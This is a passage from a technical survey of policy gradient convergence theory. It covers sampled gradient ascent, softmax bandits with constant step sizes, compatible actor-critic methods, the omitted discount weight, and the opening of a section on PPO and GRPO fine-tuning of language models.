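Bäuerle and Vasileiadis (2026), in *Markov Decision Processes of the Third Kind*, work through a finite version for neural network policies that try to give the total reward a chosen distribution. They assume the parameters stay in a compact set. Their bound on the average squared gradient, weighted by step size, shrinks in inverse proportion to the sum of the step sizes, down to a limit that depends on the number of runs per estimate. With step sizes of 1/k, the bound shrinks slowly because the sum is only 14.4 after a million steps and 28.2 after a trillion.

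Projection complicates the argument because it can bias the average step even when the noise averages to zero. Suppose p = 0, the true gradient is −0.5, and the noise is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Per unit of step size, the unprojected change in p is +0.5 or −1.5, but clipping p at 0 turns the second into 0. The average change is then +0.25, although p = 0 is stationary. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2019) handled this by measuring progress on a smoothed objective, whose value at x is the maximum of f(y) − L‖y − x‖² over all allowed y.

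### Following a flow

The other proof compares sampled ascent with exact ascent in continuous time. Ljung introduced this differential-equation method in 1977, and Kushner and Clark's 1978 book treated constrained problems.

If step k counts as ηₖ units of time, one unit contains 100 steps of size 0.01, and their noise has a total variance of at most 100 × 0.01² × σ² = 0.01σ². With steps of size 0.0001, the total is at most 0.0001σ². Over any fixed length of time, the iterates therefore follow the exact path more closely as the steps shrink.

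This path, the projected gradient flow, follows the gradient minus any component that points out of the allowed set. The objective rises along the path at a rate equal to the squared length of what remains of the gradient, so it keeps rising until the path reaches a stationary point.

Small tracking errors could still add up over infinite time. Benaïm showed in the 1990s that the limit points form a set in which one can return to any point by following the flow and making arbitrarily small jumps. The flow only raises the objective, so the jumps would have to cancel every increase. This is impossible if the objective's values at stationary points contain no interval, because the path then has to cross a gap between two such values, where the flow raises the objective by more than small jumps can lower it.

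Expected discounted reward in the direct parameterisation meets this condition because it is semi-algebraic, and a semi-algebraic function takes only finitely many values at its stationary points. In the two-partner game these values are 2/3, 1 and 2.

Therefore, if the Robbins–Monro conditions hold and the iterates stay bounded, then with probability one their distance to the set of stationary points tends to zero and the objective converges to a single value. The policy also converges if the stationary points are isolated, as in the game. Otherwise, the theorem does not rule out that the policy keeps drifting among stationary points of equal value.

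### How many samples

A bound for a finite number of steps is easiest with a constant step size. Adding up the inequality for the shortfall over T steps of size η gives

smallest E‖∇f‖² ≤ 2(f\* − f₀)/(ηT) + Lσ²η.

Taking more steps reduces only the first term of the bound. To bring the sum of the two terms down to ε², the step size η has to be proportional to ε² and the number of steps T to 1/ε⁴. Yuan and colleagues prove a more general version, which allows the variance to grow with the gradient and with the shortfall from the optimal return, and also covers the error from cutting runs short.

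For a bandit with rewards between 0 and 1 and softmax scores, L is 5/2 and σ² is at most 2. The numbers of steps that guarantee a small gradient are then:

| Gradient length ε | Exact gradients | One sample per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 500 | 400,000 |
| 0.01 | 50,000 | 4 billion |

Yuan and colleagues show that, under a form of gradient domination, order 1/ε³ samples are enough to bring the expected shortfall itself below ε. For softmax policies with the log barrier, their bound on the number of samples is of order 1/ε⁶.

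These bounds apply to the best policy in the run or to one picked from it at random. In practice, people usually keep the last policy, for which results are harder to prove.

### Samples from one continuing run

The estimates so far come from separate runs. An agent that learns during a single long run gets correlated samples, because each state depends on the one before. If a process has two equally likely states and switches between them with probability 0.01 at each step, an average over a long run has about 99 times the variance of an average over the same number of independent samples. A hundred steps therefore give about as much information as one independent sample.

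Correlation also breaks the condition on the mean, because the expected value of the next estimate, given the current state, depends on the states likely to follow rather than on the long-run average. The proofs use the fact that small steps hardly change the policy before the current state's influence fades. If this takes m steps, the policy changes by an amount of order ηm in that time, which adds an error of order η²m to each update. These errors are summable under the usual step-size conditions if m stays bounded.

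Zhang and colleagues prove a finite-sample bound of this kind for networks of agents, with extra errors because each agent estimates action values from its own neighbourhood. Without an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, the bound applies to the gradient at the best policy reached during training. With a strong enough bonus and enough exploration, it applies to the last policy, and the shortfall in the combined objective shrinks geometrically to a level set by the sampling and approximation errors.

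### Saddles and basins

Exact ascent stays at the saddle (1/3, 1/3) of the two-partner game, but sampled ascent leaves it in the first round in which the agents agree. If both choose a, both probabilities rise by 3η, and if both choose b, both fall by 0.75η. The expected change is zero, but every change is along the direction in which the objective curves upwards.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues proved in 2020 that stochastic gradient methods on unconstrained problems avoid strict saddles with probability one from every starting point. The theorem requires noise in every direction, which the game does not have at its saddle. But noise along the rising direction is enough to leave this saddle.

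The same noise can carry a policy from one basin to the other. With η = 1/2, the step size of the earlier exact runs, the first agreement decides everything. If both agents choose a, p rises by 1/(2p), which takes it to 1 from any starting value. If both choose b, p falls by 1/(4(1 − p)), which always takes it to 0. The same holds for q, and rounds with different choices change nothing. The probability of ending at the better agreement is therefore

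pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

From (0.2, 0.3), where exact ascent always ends at the worse agreement, sampled ascent reaches the better one about 10% of the time. From (0.5, 0.5), where exact ascent always reaches the better agreement, sampled ascent fails to reach it half the time. Over uniformly random starts, sampled ascent also fails half the time, compared with 22% for exact ascent.

A floor of 0.01 makes these outcomes temporary. At (0.01, 0.01), both agents choose a in the same round with probability 0.0001, and when they do, the policy moves to (0.99, 0.99). From there, it moves back when both choose b, which has the same probability. The policy keeps switching about once every 10,000 rounds and spends half its time at each agreement, so the average payoff is 1.47.

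With much smaller steps, switching basins requires a long series of lucky rounds and becomes extremely rare, so the policy usually ends in the basin where exact ascent would have ended.

### Committing too early

In a bandit, the best arm is the only local maximum, but a softmax policy can still spend a very long time near a worse arm. Sampling makes this more likely because the policy also determines which arms the agent observes. A few early plays of a mediocre arm raise its probability, which leads to more plays of that arm and fewer chances to discover a better one.

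*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) shows that sampling can reverse the ranking of methods. Natural policy gradient is much faster than plain softmax gradient when gradients are exact. With samples, natural policy gradient adds ηR/π(a) to the score of the arm it plays, and it can keep playing a suboptimal arm forever.

Suppose two arms always give rewards of 1 and 0.9, the agent starts with equal probabilities, and η = 1. If the agent plays the worse arm first, that arm's score rises by 1.8 and its probability rises to 0.86. A second play raises the probability to 0.95, and a third to 0.98. As the agent keeps playing the worse arm, the chance of playing the better one shrinks geometrically. These chances therefore have a finite sum, which keeps the product of the worse arm's probabilities above zero. That product is 0.39, the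 probability that the agent plays the worse arm in every round.

The plain softmax update multiplies each change by the probability of the other arm, so it slows down as the policy becomes more certain. If the agent has played only the worse arm for t rounds, the better arm still has a probability of about 1/(1.8t). These probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent will eventually play the better arm, but the chance that it has not done so after n rounds falls only like n^(−0.56).

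Mei and colleagues turn this comparison into a general test. Suppose a method samples the same action forever, and the total probability of all other actions shrinks like 1/tᶜ. They call the exponent c the committal rate. It is 1 for the plain softmax gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. A method can converge to the best action with probability one only if the rate is at most 1 for every worse action. They also prove that, within a broad class of methods with no advance information about which actions are good, any method that converges faster than 1/t with positive probability must sometimes converge to the wrong action.

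Their analysis assumes positive, noiseless rewards, so the failures come entirely from the choice of actions. They suggest running a fast method several times and keeping the best result. If 40% of runs fail, ten independent runs all fail with probability about 0.0001.

### Constant steps in bandits

Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, show that softmax bandits converge with a constant step size, although the noise floor Lσ²η suggests they would not. Near a corner of the simplex, the agent almost always plays the favoured arm, and the update for that arm is tiny. They prove that the mean squared size of the gradient estimate is at most a constant times the length of the true gradient, and the curvature of the objective has a similar bound. Together, these bounds limit the loss from noise to order η²‖∇f‖², which is smaller than the gain of η‖∇f‖²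 when η is small enough.

For K arms with different mean rewards, all between −1 and 1, their theorem uses the step size

η = Δ²/(40K^(3/2)),

where Δ is the smallest difference between any two means. The policy then converges to the best arm with probability one. For the earlier bandit with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, this gives η = 0.00005, about 8,000 times smaller than the 2/5 for exact gradients. The long plateaus remain. In simulations with ten arms, they also found that subtracting the average past reward could make them worse. When the policy is stuck on a mediocre arm, this baseline is close to that arm's reward, so a rare play of the best arm raises its score by less.

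*Small steps no more* (2025) removes the limit on the step size. For any constant step, the policy converges to the best arm with probability one, again if no two arms have the same mean. The proof runs as follows:

- If the agent plays an arm only finitely often, that arm's score stays bounded.
- If it played only one arm infinitely often, all scores would stay bounded and every arm would keep a positive probability. It would then play every arm infinitely often, which is a contradiction. So at least two arms recur forever.
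- Suppose the best arm is not among them. The worst recurring arm eventually pays less than the policy's average, so its score stays bounded above, while the best arm's score stays bounded below. The ratio of their probabilities is then bounded, which is impossible if the agent plays one infinitely often and the other only finitely often.
- Once the best arm recurs, the worse arms lose their probability one after another, starting with the worst.

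The theorem does not bound how long convergence takes. In the two-armed example with η = 100, a single play of the worse arm at the start reduces the better arm's probability to about 10⁻³⁹. The paper's simulations used four arms with means of 0.2, 0.05, −0.1 and −0.4. With step sizes of 1 and 10, all ten runs came close to the optimum. With a step size of 100, one run in ten was still stuck after a million rounds, and with a step size of 1,000, three in ten were. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the theorem to scores that are linear functions of given features, under conditions on the features and rewards.

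Regret measures how much total reward such delays lose compared with always playing the best arm. For two arms, *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for Bandits?* (Baudry, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) finds a sharp step-size threshold proportional to the difference Δ between their means. Regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds when the step size is below this threshold, but can grow like a power of that number when it is above.

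More arms can require much smaller steps. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) studies a continuous-time model in which two arms have means of 1 and 1 − Δ and many others have a mean of 0. The scores of the two good arms rise together while the others fall, and whichever good arm is ahead gains faster. During this phase, the better arm's advantage creates a lead of order Δ, while noise creates a random lead of order √η, where η is the step size. If η is much larger than Δ², noise largely determines which of the two leads. By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, one of the good arms has almost all of it, and it is often the wrong one. With enough arms, the regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

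Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves a matching guarantee for ordinary discrete rounds. Over n rounds with k arms, regret is at most of order k log(k) log(n)/η if

η ≤ Δ²/(120 Δₘₐₓ log(nk)),

where Δ and Δₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest differences between the best arm and a worse one. For the three-armed bandit and a million rounds, the limit is about 0.000006. The paper also reports that Baudry and colleagues found a small error in the 2023 proof of logarithmic regret, and that the corrected argument probably gives a power of the logarithm instead. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) proves logarithmic regret for small steps in a continuous-time model where several worse arms may have equal means.

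Small steps matter mainly at the start, when a random lead can decide the outcome. Once the best arm is safely ahead, larger steps would speed up convergence. Both *Small steps no more* and Lattimore therefore suggest step sizes that increase over time, the opposite of the Robbins–Monro schedule. However, Lattimore points out that the agent does not know which arm is best, so it cannot tell when to increase them safely.

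## Actor and critic: convergence with function approximation

Much of the noise in sampled gradients comes from the returns of single runs. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by learning a second function, the critic, alongside the policy, or actor. The critic estimates action values from all the data so far. With many states, it has far fewer parameters than there are action values, so almost all of its estimates have some error. The gradient computed from them can still be exact if the errors are of a certain kind.

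### A critic that is wrong in every state

A linear softmax policy gives each state and action a list of features φ(s, a) and makes the action's probability in that state proportional to exp(θ · φ(s, a)). The policy with one shared probability in the earlier two-state process is an example. In that process, staying on the left gives a reward of −1, staying on the right gives 0, changing sides gives −2, and the discount factor γ is 0.8. The only feature is 1 for going right and 0 for going left, so the single parameter θ sets the probability p of going right in both states.

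The gradient of log π(a|s) is the feature list minus its average under the policy:

ψ(s, a) = φ(s, a) − Σ_b π(b|s) φ(s, b).

Here ψ is 1 − p for going right and −p for going left. The gradient of the objective is

∇V = Σ d(s) π(a|s) ψ(s, a) Q(s, a) / (1 − γ),

where the sum runs over states and actions.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, call a critic compatible if its gradient in its own parameters equals ψ. The natural choice is f(s, a) = w · ψ(s, a). Suppose w minimises the squared error between f and Q, weighted by the policy's visits. The derivative of this error is then zero, so

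Σ d(s) π(a|s) ψ(s, a) [Q(s, a) − f(s, a)] = 0.

By this equation, replacing Q with f leaves the gradient unchanged. The critic f may be far from Q, but its error is orthogonal to every direction in which the policy can change. So f(s, a) ψ(s, a) is an unbiased estimate of the gradient if the agent samples states and actions from its own policy with the right weights.

The table compares critics in the two-state process at p = 0.2. Each critic has one coefficient, fitted by least squares. Two are incompatible because they distinguish the actions in only one state.

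| Action values from | Extra cost of going right, from the left | Extra cost of going right, from the right | Mean squared error | Gradient of the cost in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 1.32 | −1.68 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Compatible critic | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.48 |
| Critic for the left state only | 1.32 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| Critic for the right state only | 0 | −1.68 | 0.21 | −0.32 |

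The compatible critic gives the exact gradient, even though it has the largest error in the action values and the wrong sign on the right. Both incompatible critics fit the action values better but give the wrong gradient, and for one of them the gradient has the wrong sign.

A compatible critic averages to zero over the actions in each state, so it approximates the advantage rather than Q. Adding a function of the state to the critic, like adding a baseline, affects only the variance of the gradient estimate. Sutton and colleagues credit Tsitsiklis with observing that critics linear in ψ may be the only compatible ones. If so, the condition rules out most neural network critics.

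### What the convergence theorem concludes

Sutton and colleagues use this result to prove a convergence theorem under the following assumptions:

- The policy and the critic are differentiable, and the critic is compatible.
- The second derivatives of the action probabilities are bounded, and so are the rewards.
- The actor's step sizes tend to zero and have an infinite sum.
- Before every actor step, the critic satisfies the orthogonality equation exactly for the current policy.

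The last assumption makes every update an exact gradient step, and the second makes the objective L-smooth. A standard proposition on gradient methods from Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* then implies that the gradient tends to zero.

The theorem establishes only that the gradient tends to zero, although the paper describes this as convergence to a locally optimal policy. In the two-state process, the gradient is zero at the worst policy in the class, p = 0.325 or θ ≈ −0.73, so an actor that starts there never moves. From any lower p, the actor approaches the poor local optimum of always going left. The gradient tends to zero in both cases. Compatible features remove the effect of the critic's error but do not change the shape of the objective.

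### Two speeds of learning

In practice the critic cannot start afresh and converge before every actor step. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, let both learn at once from a single continuing run, with the aim of minimising the average cost per step. At each step, their algorithm does the following:

- It observes the cost, the next state and the next action.
- It computes the temporal difference, which is the cost minus the estimated average cost, plus the critic's value for the next state and action, minus its value for the current ones.
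- It changes the critic's coefficients in proportion to this difference and to a fading sum of recent features. A parameter λ between 0 and 1 sets how slowly the sum fades.
- It moves the actor along the critic's value times ψ, and shortens this step when the critic's coefficients are large.

If the policy stayed fixed, a critic with λ = 1 would converge to the least-squares fit, the projection of the true action values onto the functions it can represent. With λ below 1, it converges to a different fixed point, a function left unchanged by an expected temporal-difference update followed by projection. For discounted state values, Nota and Thomas (2019) recall in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the error at this point is at most a constant multiple of the smallest error the features allow. For λ = 0, the multiple is 1/√(1 − γ²), or about 2.3 at γ = 0.9. With λ below 1, the critic's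 error is no longer exactly orthogonal to ψ, so the actor's direction is biased even if the features are compatible.

The actor's step sizes βₖ and the critic's step sizes αₖ both satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions, and βₖ/αₖ tends to zero fast enough that some power of it has a finite sum. For example, with βₖ = 1/k and αₖ = 1/k^0.6, the critic's steps are about 40 times as large as the actor's after 10,000 steps and about 250 times as large after a million. The critic needs about 1/αₖ steps to adjust to a new policy, and the actor moves only a distance of order βₖ/αₖ in that time. The policy therefore stays almost constant while the critic adjusts, so the critic is almost settled at each actor step and its error depends only on the current policy. By the differential-equation method, the actor then follows a flow in which the critic is always at its fixed point for the current policy.

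Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that with λ = 1, the lower limit of the gradient's length is zero with probability one. They also show that for any ε > 0, the lower limit is below ε if λ is close enough to 1. A lower limit of zero means that the gradient becomes arbitrarily small infinitely often, but it could still grow in between, so the result is weaker than convergence to zero.

The theorem also requires conditions that softmax policies can violate. The critic's features must be bounded, be able to represent ψ, and stay clearly distinct from one another and from a constant under every policy. In the two-state process, the mean square of ψ is p(1 − p), which vanishes as the policy becomes deterministic, and adding more bounded features cannot prevent this. The theorem therefore covers this process only if p stays bounded away from 0 and 1. Konda and Tsitsiklis recommend extra features for milder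 cases, where ψ is nearly zero or its entries are nearly dependent at some policies.

A fast critic with a slow actor works like policy iteration, which evaluates a policy fully before improving it. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (2022) reverses the speeds, so the policy adapts almost fully to the current values before they change much, as in value iteration. The paper proves convergence when a table stores a separate entry for each state and action, and in its experiments the reversed method performed about as well as the usual one.

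### The effect of a biased critic

Suppose the actor moves along h = g + e, where g is the true gradient and the error e has length at most b. For an L-smooth objective without constraints and a step size η of at most 1/L,

f(x⁺) − f(x) ≥ η g · h − (L/2)η²‖h‖².

Substituting 2g · h = ‖g‖² + ‖h‖² − ‖e‖² gives

f(x⁺) − f(x) ≥ (η/2)(‖g‖² − b²) + (η/2)(1 − Lη)‖h‖² ≥ (η/2)(‖g‖² − b²).

The objective therefore rises whenever the gradient is longer than b. Adding up T steps, the smallest squared gradient is at most

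b² + 2(f\* − f₀)/(ηT).

The second term vanishes as T grows, so the actor keeps returning to a region where the gradient's length is at most about b. No better general bound is possible, because the actor stops wherever the error cancels the gradient (e = −g). With sampled gradients, noise adds another term, as before.

A small b does not guarantee a small shortfall. On the plateau in the earlier three-armed bandit, the shortfall was 0.1 but the gradient's length was only 0.0009, so a critic bias of 0.001 could cancel the gradient and keep the policy there forever.

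Bias can also help by accident. In the two-state process, the critic for only the left state makes the actor move towards always going left from every p below 0.75, instead of every p below 0.325. But with the critic for only the right state, the actor reaches the best policy from every start. If it starts at p = 0.2, the cost first rises, because the bias of 0.80 exceeds the gradient of 0.48, and then falls to 1.2 once p passes the peak.

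### When the critic does not settle

The two-speed argument requires a critic that converges for every fixed policy. Nota and Thomas point out that the convergence guarantee for temporal-difference learning does not extend to nonlinear critics in general, which can diverge. If the critic diverges, the actor no longer has a bounded b.

Linear critics can diverge too if the data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 ends the process, and all rewards are zero. The critic estimates the two values as w and 2w, so w = 0 is correct. An update in state 1 adds a step size times (γ · 2w − w) to w. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 0.1, this multiplies w by 1.08. An update in state 2 multiplies it by 0.6. If the data follow the process, both updates occur equally often and w shrinks to zero. But if the data contain only transitions from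 state 1, w grows 2,200-fold in a hundred updates.

Data from another policy also weight the states differently. A compatible critic's error is then orthogonal to ψ under the wrong weights, so the gradient estimate is biased again.

Equal step sizes invalidate the two-speed argument, but the method may still converge. Suppose the critic's fixed point moves by at most K times the distance the actor moves. Each actor step has a length of about β‖g‖, and the critic removes a fraction α of its error per step. Leaving out noise, the critic's error then levels off at about

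(β/α) K ‖g‖.

This lag shrinks with the gradient. If (β/α)K is at most 1/2, the bias is at most half the gradient, and every step still achieves at least three quarters of the rise guaranteed without bias. A fixed ratio of step sizes can therefore work if it is small enough, but if it is too large, the bias can exceed the gradient and the argument fails.

Chen and Zhao proved in 2023 that a method with proportional step sizes and a linear critic needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples to bring the gradient's length below ε, apart from logarithmic factors and the critic's approximation error. This is the same order as for sampled gradients without a critic. An earlier bound for the two-speed method was on the order of 1/ε⁵.

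### Natural policy gradient with an approximate critic

The coefficients w of a compatible critic also give the natural policy gradient, apart from a constant factor, because the orthogonality equation can be written as Fw = (1 − γ)∇V, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The actor can update its parameters by adding ηw. Near p = 0 in the two-state process, the plain gradient in θ vanishes, while w stays near 1.56. The natural gradient therefore avoids the slowdown, but here it only approaches the poor local optimum faster.

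Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee for a close variant. At each iteration, it fits Q by w · φ(s, a), with the length of w limited to W, and then adds ηw to θ. Training runs start from a chosen distribution ν over states and actions. For any comparison policy π\*, and with features of length at most B, the expected shortfall of the best of T policies is at most

(BW/(1 − γ)) √(2 log|A|/T) + √(4|A|κε_stat/(1 − γ)³) + √(4|A|ε_bias)/(1 − γ).

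The first term shrinks with more iterations. The others depend on three quantities:

- The statistical error ε_stat is the extra mean squared error of the fitted critic compared with the best linear critic on the training distribution. It comes from having finitely many samples.
- The transfer error ε_bias is the mean squared error of that best critic on the states that π\* visits, with actions chosen uniformly.
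- The conditioning number κ is the largest ratio between the mean square of a linear function of the features on those states and actions and its mean square under ν.

The proof extends the relative-entropy argument for exact natural gradients. The performance difference lemma weights the advantages by how often π\* visits each state, so the critic's errors matter on the states π\* visits rather than those the current policy visits.

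If we know only the approximation error ε_approx, which is the best critic's mean squared error on the training data, the bound on ε_bias depends on coverage. Let C be the largest value, over all state-action pairs, of a pair's probability in the comparison data divided by its probability under ν. Then ε_bias is at most Cε_approx/(1 − γ). Collecting more samples reduces ε_stat but not ε_approx.

Keeping the statistical error small requires only good conditioning, a weaker condition than coverage. If π\* spends all its time in a state that ν almost never selects, C is huge, but κ can still be small if that state's features resemble those of common states. Agarwal and colleagues note that there is always a ν for which κ is at most polynomial in the number of features, regardless of the number of states.

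This guarantee compares the learned policy with a good policy, which convergence to a stationary point alone does not do. If all action values are linear in the features, the transfer error is zero, and the method matches the best policy given enough samples and iterations. The bound depends on average errors, which regression can control, whereas earlier bounds for approximate policy iteration depend on the critic's largest error in any state.

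The guarantee requires an assumption about the critic at every policy along the way, and the bound is sensitive to it. With two actions, γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, values range up to 10. A typical critic error of 0.1 on the comparison states gives ε_bias = 0.01, which makes the last term 2.8. If we know only that the error is 0.1 on the training data and that C is 10, the term grows to 28, which is more than any possible loss. In the two-state process, one coefficient cannot represent an extra cost that is positive on the left and negative on the right, so the transfer error stays large and the theorem does not rule out the poor local optimum.

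A result from May 2026 improves the speed when the action values are exact. Nanda and Chen (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient as Doubly Smoothed Policy Iteration*, show that the method computes a weighted average of all past action values and then chooses a softmax policy for this average. If the newest values always get weight ρ, the largest shortfall in any state after k steps is at most

(1 − (1 − γ)ρ)ᵏ⁻¹ (γδ₀ + 1),

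where δ₀ is the largest shortfall at the start. With γ = 0.9, ρ = 1/2 and δ₀ = 10, the bound reaches 0.1 after 91 steps. The earlier bounds for natural policy gradient gave 2,000 steps with a fixed step size and 530 with a growing one.

With a constant ρ, the natural gradient steps grow by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ) each time, so they double when ρ = 1/2. This growth matters because, as Cen and Chi report, the 1/T rate of natural policy gradient with a fixed step size cannot be improved in general. Nanda and Chen state that the same rate holds with linear function approximation, up to an approximation error. Their result does not cover learning from samples, where natural policy gradient can commit too early.

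### The missing discount factor

All these results assume that the actor weights each state as the gradient of the discounted objective requires. A visit at time t should have weight γᵗ, but most implementations weight all visits equally and use γ only inside the action values. Nota and Thomas examined the eight policy gradient algorithms in the stable-baselines library and found that none applied the weight γᵗ. Only one of the eight accompanying papers mentioned the omission.

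The resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Nota and Thomas show this with the process from the start of this account, in which going right in state 1 and then up in state 2 earns a reward of 1. With softmax scores θ₁ and θ₂ for these two actions, and p and q for their probabilities, the update without the weight is

(γ p(1 − p)q, p q(1 − q)).

The true gradient has an extra factor γ in the second entry. If the update were the gradient of some function J, the rise in J between two points would be the same along every route. With γ = 0.9, moving from p = q = 1/2 to p = q = 3/4 would give a total rise of 0.9 × 1/2 × 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.3 if p changes first, and 1/2 × 1/4 + 0.9 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 0.29375 if q changes first. The totals differ, so no such J exists.

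The convergence proof relies on an objective that rises at every step, so it does not apply directly to this update. In this example the policy still improves, because both entries are positive. With shared parameters, however, it can converge to the worst policy. In another example from Nota and Thomas, an agent acts in two successive states with the same probability p of choosing action 1:

| State | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 2 |
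|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | −1 |
| Second | −2, then 100 | 2, then −100 |

With γ = 0, the discounted objective counts only the first reward. Action 1 is best for both this objective and the undiscounted total. But the update counts the immediate rewards in both states equally, which gives 2p(1 − p) − 4p(1 − p) = −2p(1 − p). This is always negative, so p tends to 0 and the undiscounted total tends to −99, the lowest possible value. In this example any γ above 0.01 reverses the sign, but Nota and Thomas note that the update fails in the same way at γ = 0.99 or higher in problems with longer delays. Their result concerns the plain update with exact action values, not natural gradients or updates with an entropy bonus.

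Restoring the weight leaves most of the data in a long run with almost no influence. At γ = 0.99, a visit at time 500 counts less than 1% as much as a visit at the start. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) therefore treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total reward. On this view, discounting inside the action values adds some bias but reduces variance, and may also make the values easier for a critic to represent.

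In *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recover part of the theory for the discounted objective. They study the expected update when a program samples states uniformly from its recorded runs. If the policy has separate parameters for every state, the value converges to the optimum for any constant step size, in both the direct and the softmax parameterisation. The theorem requires that training can start in every non-terminal state, and that under every policy the process is either certain to end or keeps visiting all its states without a fixed cycle.

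In this case, each weight only rescales the update in its own state. Every update still favours the actions with higher advantages, and no state's weight tends to zero, so the update can reach the optimum even though it is not a gradient.

The weights do affect the speed. For softmax policies with a unique best action in every state, Wang and colleagues find that the long-run ratio between the shortfalls with and without the mismatch is the average over states of

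(discounted share of visits) / (undiscounted share of visits),

where both shares refer to the optimal policy. In one of their examples, the process spends 80% of its time in state 1 and 20% in state 2 under every policy, and γ is 0.7. If 99% of runs start in state 1, the discounted shares are 92% and 8%. The ratio is (0.92/0.8 + 0.08/0.2)/2 = 0.775, so the usual update has the smaller shortfall. If 99% of runs start in state 2, the ratio is 1.94. The discounted objective then depends mostly on state 2, to which the usual update gives only a fifth of the weight.

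With shared parameters, the bias argument applies, with b equal to the distance between the two update directions. Wang and colleagues prove that b is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so the lower limit of the squared gradient is at most of order (1 − γ)². This bound is consistent with the worst-policy example, where γ is 0 and b is too large for the bound to be useful.

The gradient in this bound is an average over visited states. The ordinary gradient is a sum over them, so in a process that never ends it is 1/(1 − γ) times as long, and the bound on its length does not shrink as γ approaches 1. The values grow by the same factor, so the average is a reasonable measure.

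Wang and colleagues also trained neural network actors and critics on two small grid worlds and a swinging-arm task, with ten runs per setting. The usual and corrected updates became more alike as γ approached 1. At smaller γ, the usual update often learned faster, although the corrected update improved faster at first in some settings on one grid world.

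## Fine-tuning language models by policy gradient

Developers also use policy gradients to train language models, whose networks are far larger than those in the grid worlds. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a softmax distribution. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces a base model. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model answers prompts, each answer receives a reward, and policy gradient steps raise the expected reward. The reward can come from a second network that predicts human preferences, or from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem. Training with the second kind of reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

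### Which assumptions hold

We can treat each prompt as a decision situation and each complete answer as an action. A policy then gives each prompt a distribution over answers, so it is again a point in a product of simplices. With 50,000 possible tokens and answers of 100 tokens, each simplex has about 10⁴⁷⁰ corners.

A network uses the same parameters for all prompts, which restricts the policies it can represent, so poor local optima are possible. If the distribution over answers could be chosen freely for each prompt, the expected reward would be linear in the answer probabilities, and every stationary point would be optimal.

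| Assumption of the convergence theorem | Does it hold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The objective has an upper bound | yes | rewards have a maximum |
| The objective is L-smooth | only on bounded regions | a deep network's slopes grow with its weights |
| The parameters stay bounded | not guaranteed | short runs and penalties only discourage large changes |
| Gradients are unbiased | only for fresh samples | most methods reuse samples |
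| Steps are small | mostly, by design | developers use low learning rates and clipping |
| The objective stays fixed | depends on the method | some methods rescale rewards or change the penalty during training |

Smoothness can fail, for example, when a network computes a score as the product of two weights, a and b. The slope of the score with respect to a is b, which can be arbitrarily large, so no single L works for all weights.

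### Several steps on the same answers

Generating answers is expensive, so proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes several steps on each batch. Let ρ be an answer's current probability divided by its probability when the model generated it, and let A be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) A),

where clip moves ρ to the nearest value between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. With δ = 0.2, a good answer that had probability 0.10 stops contributing to the gradient once its probability passes 0.12. A bad one stops once its probability falls below 0.08. In practice, PPO usually applies the ratio to each token separately.

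At the first step on a batch, every ratio is 1 and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. Later steps use outdated samples and advantages. Döring, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO*, show that the resulting bias is at most a constant R times the distance the parameters have moved since sampling. They assume that the gradient of log π is bounded and changes at a limited rate. For C batches with K exact steps each and a step size η below 1/L, they prove

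smallest ‖∇J‖² ≤ 2(J\* − J₀)/(ηCK) + η²(K − 1)(2K − 1)R²G²/6,

where J is the objective and G bounds the length of the update direction. With K = 1, the second term vanishes and the usual bound for gradient ascent remains. The second term is 3.5η²R²G² for K = 4 and 28.5η²R²G² for K = 10. More batches do not reduce it, but smaller steps do.

Clipping adds its own bias because it drops some answers from the average. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) shows that if the KL divergence between the old and new policies is at most κ, at most a fraction √(2κ)/δ of the samples reach the clipping range. For δ = 0.2, this bound is 10% at κ = 0.0002, but it rises to 100% at κ = 0.02 and so no longer restricts anything.

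With small enough steps, however, clipping does not change which policies are stationary on average. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) proves this by considering the first step on each batch. If the expected unclipped update is zero, the policy does not move, so nothing is clipped. In the paper's experiments with exact expectations, clipping affected 54–100% of samples early in training, yet every run converged to the fixed point of the unclipped update.

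Clipping can still determine whether a run succeeds. In experiments in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), training collapsed without clipping, while removing the ratio ρ but keeping clipping made little difference to how well training worked.

### Comparing answers within a group

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without a critic. It generates a group of answers to each prompt and computes each answer's advantage as

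A = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + a small constant).

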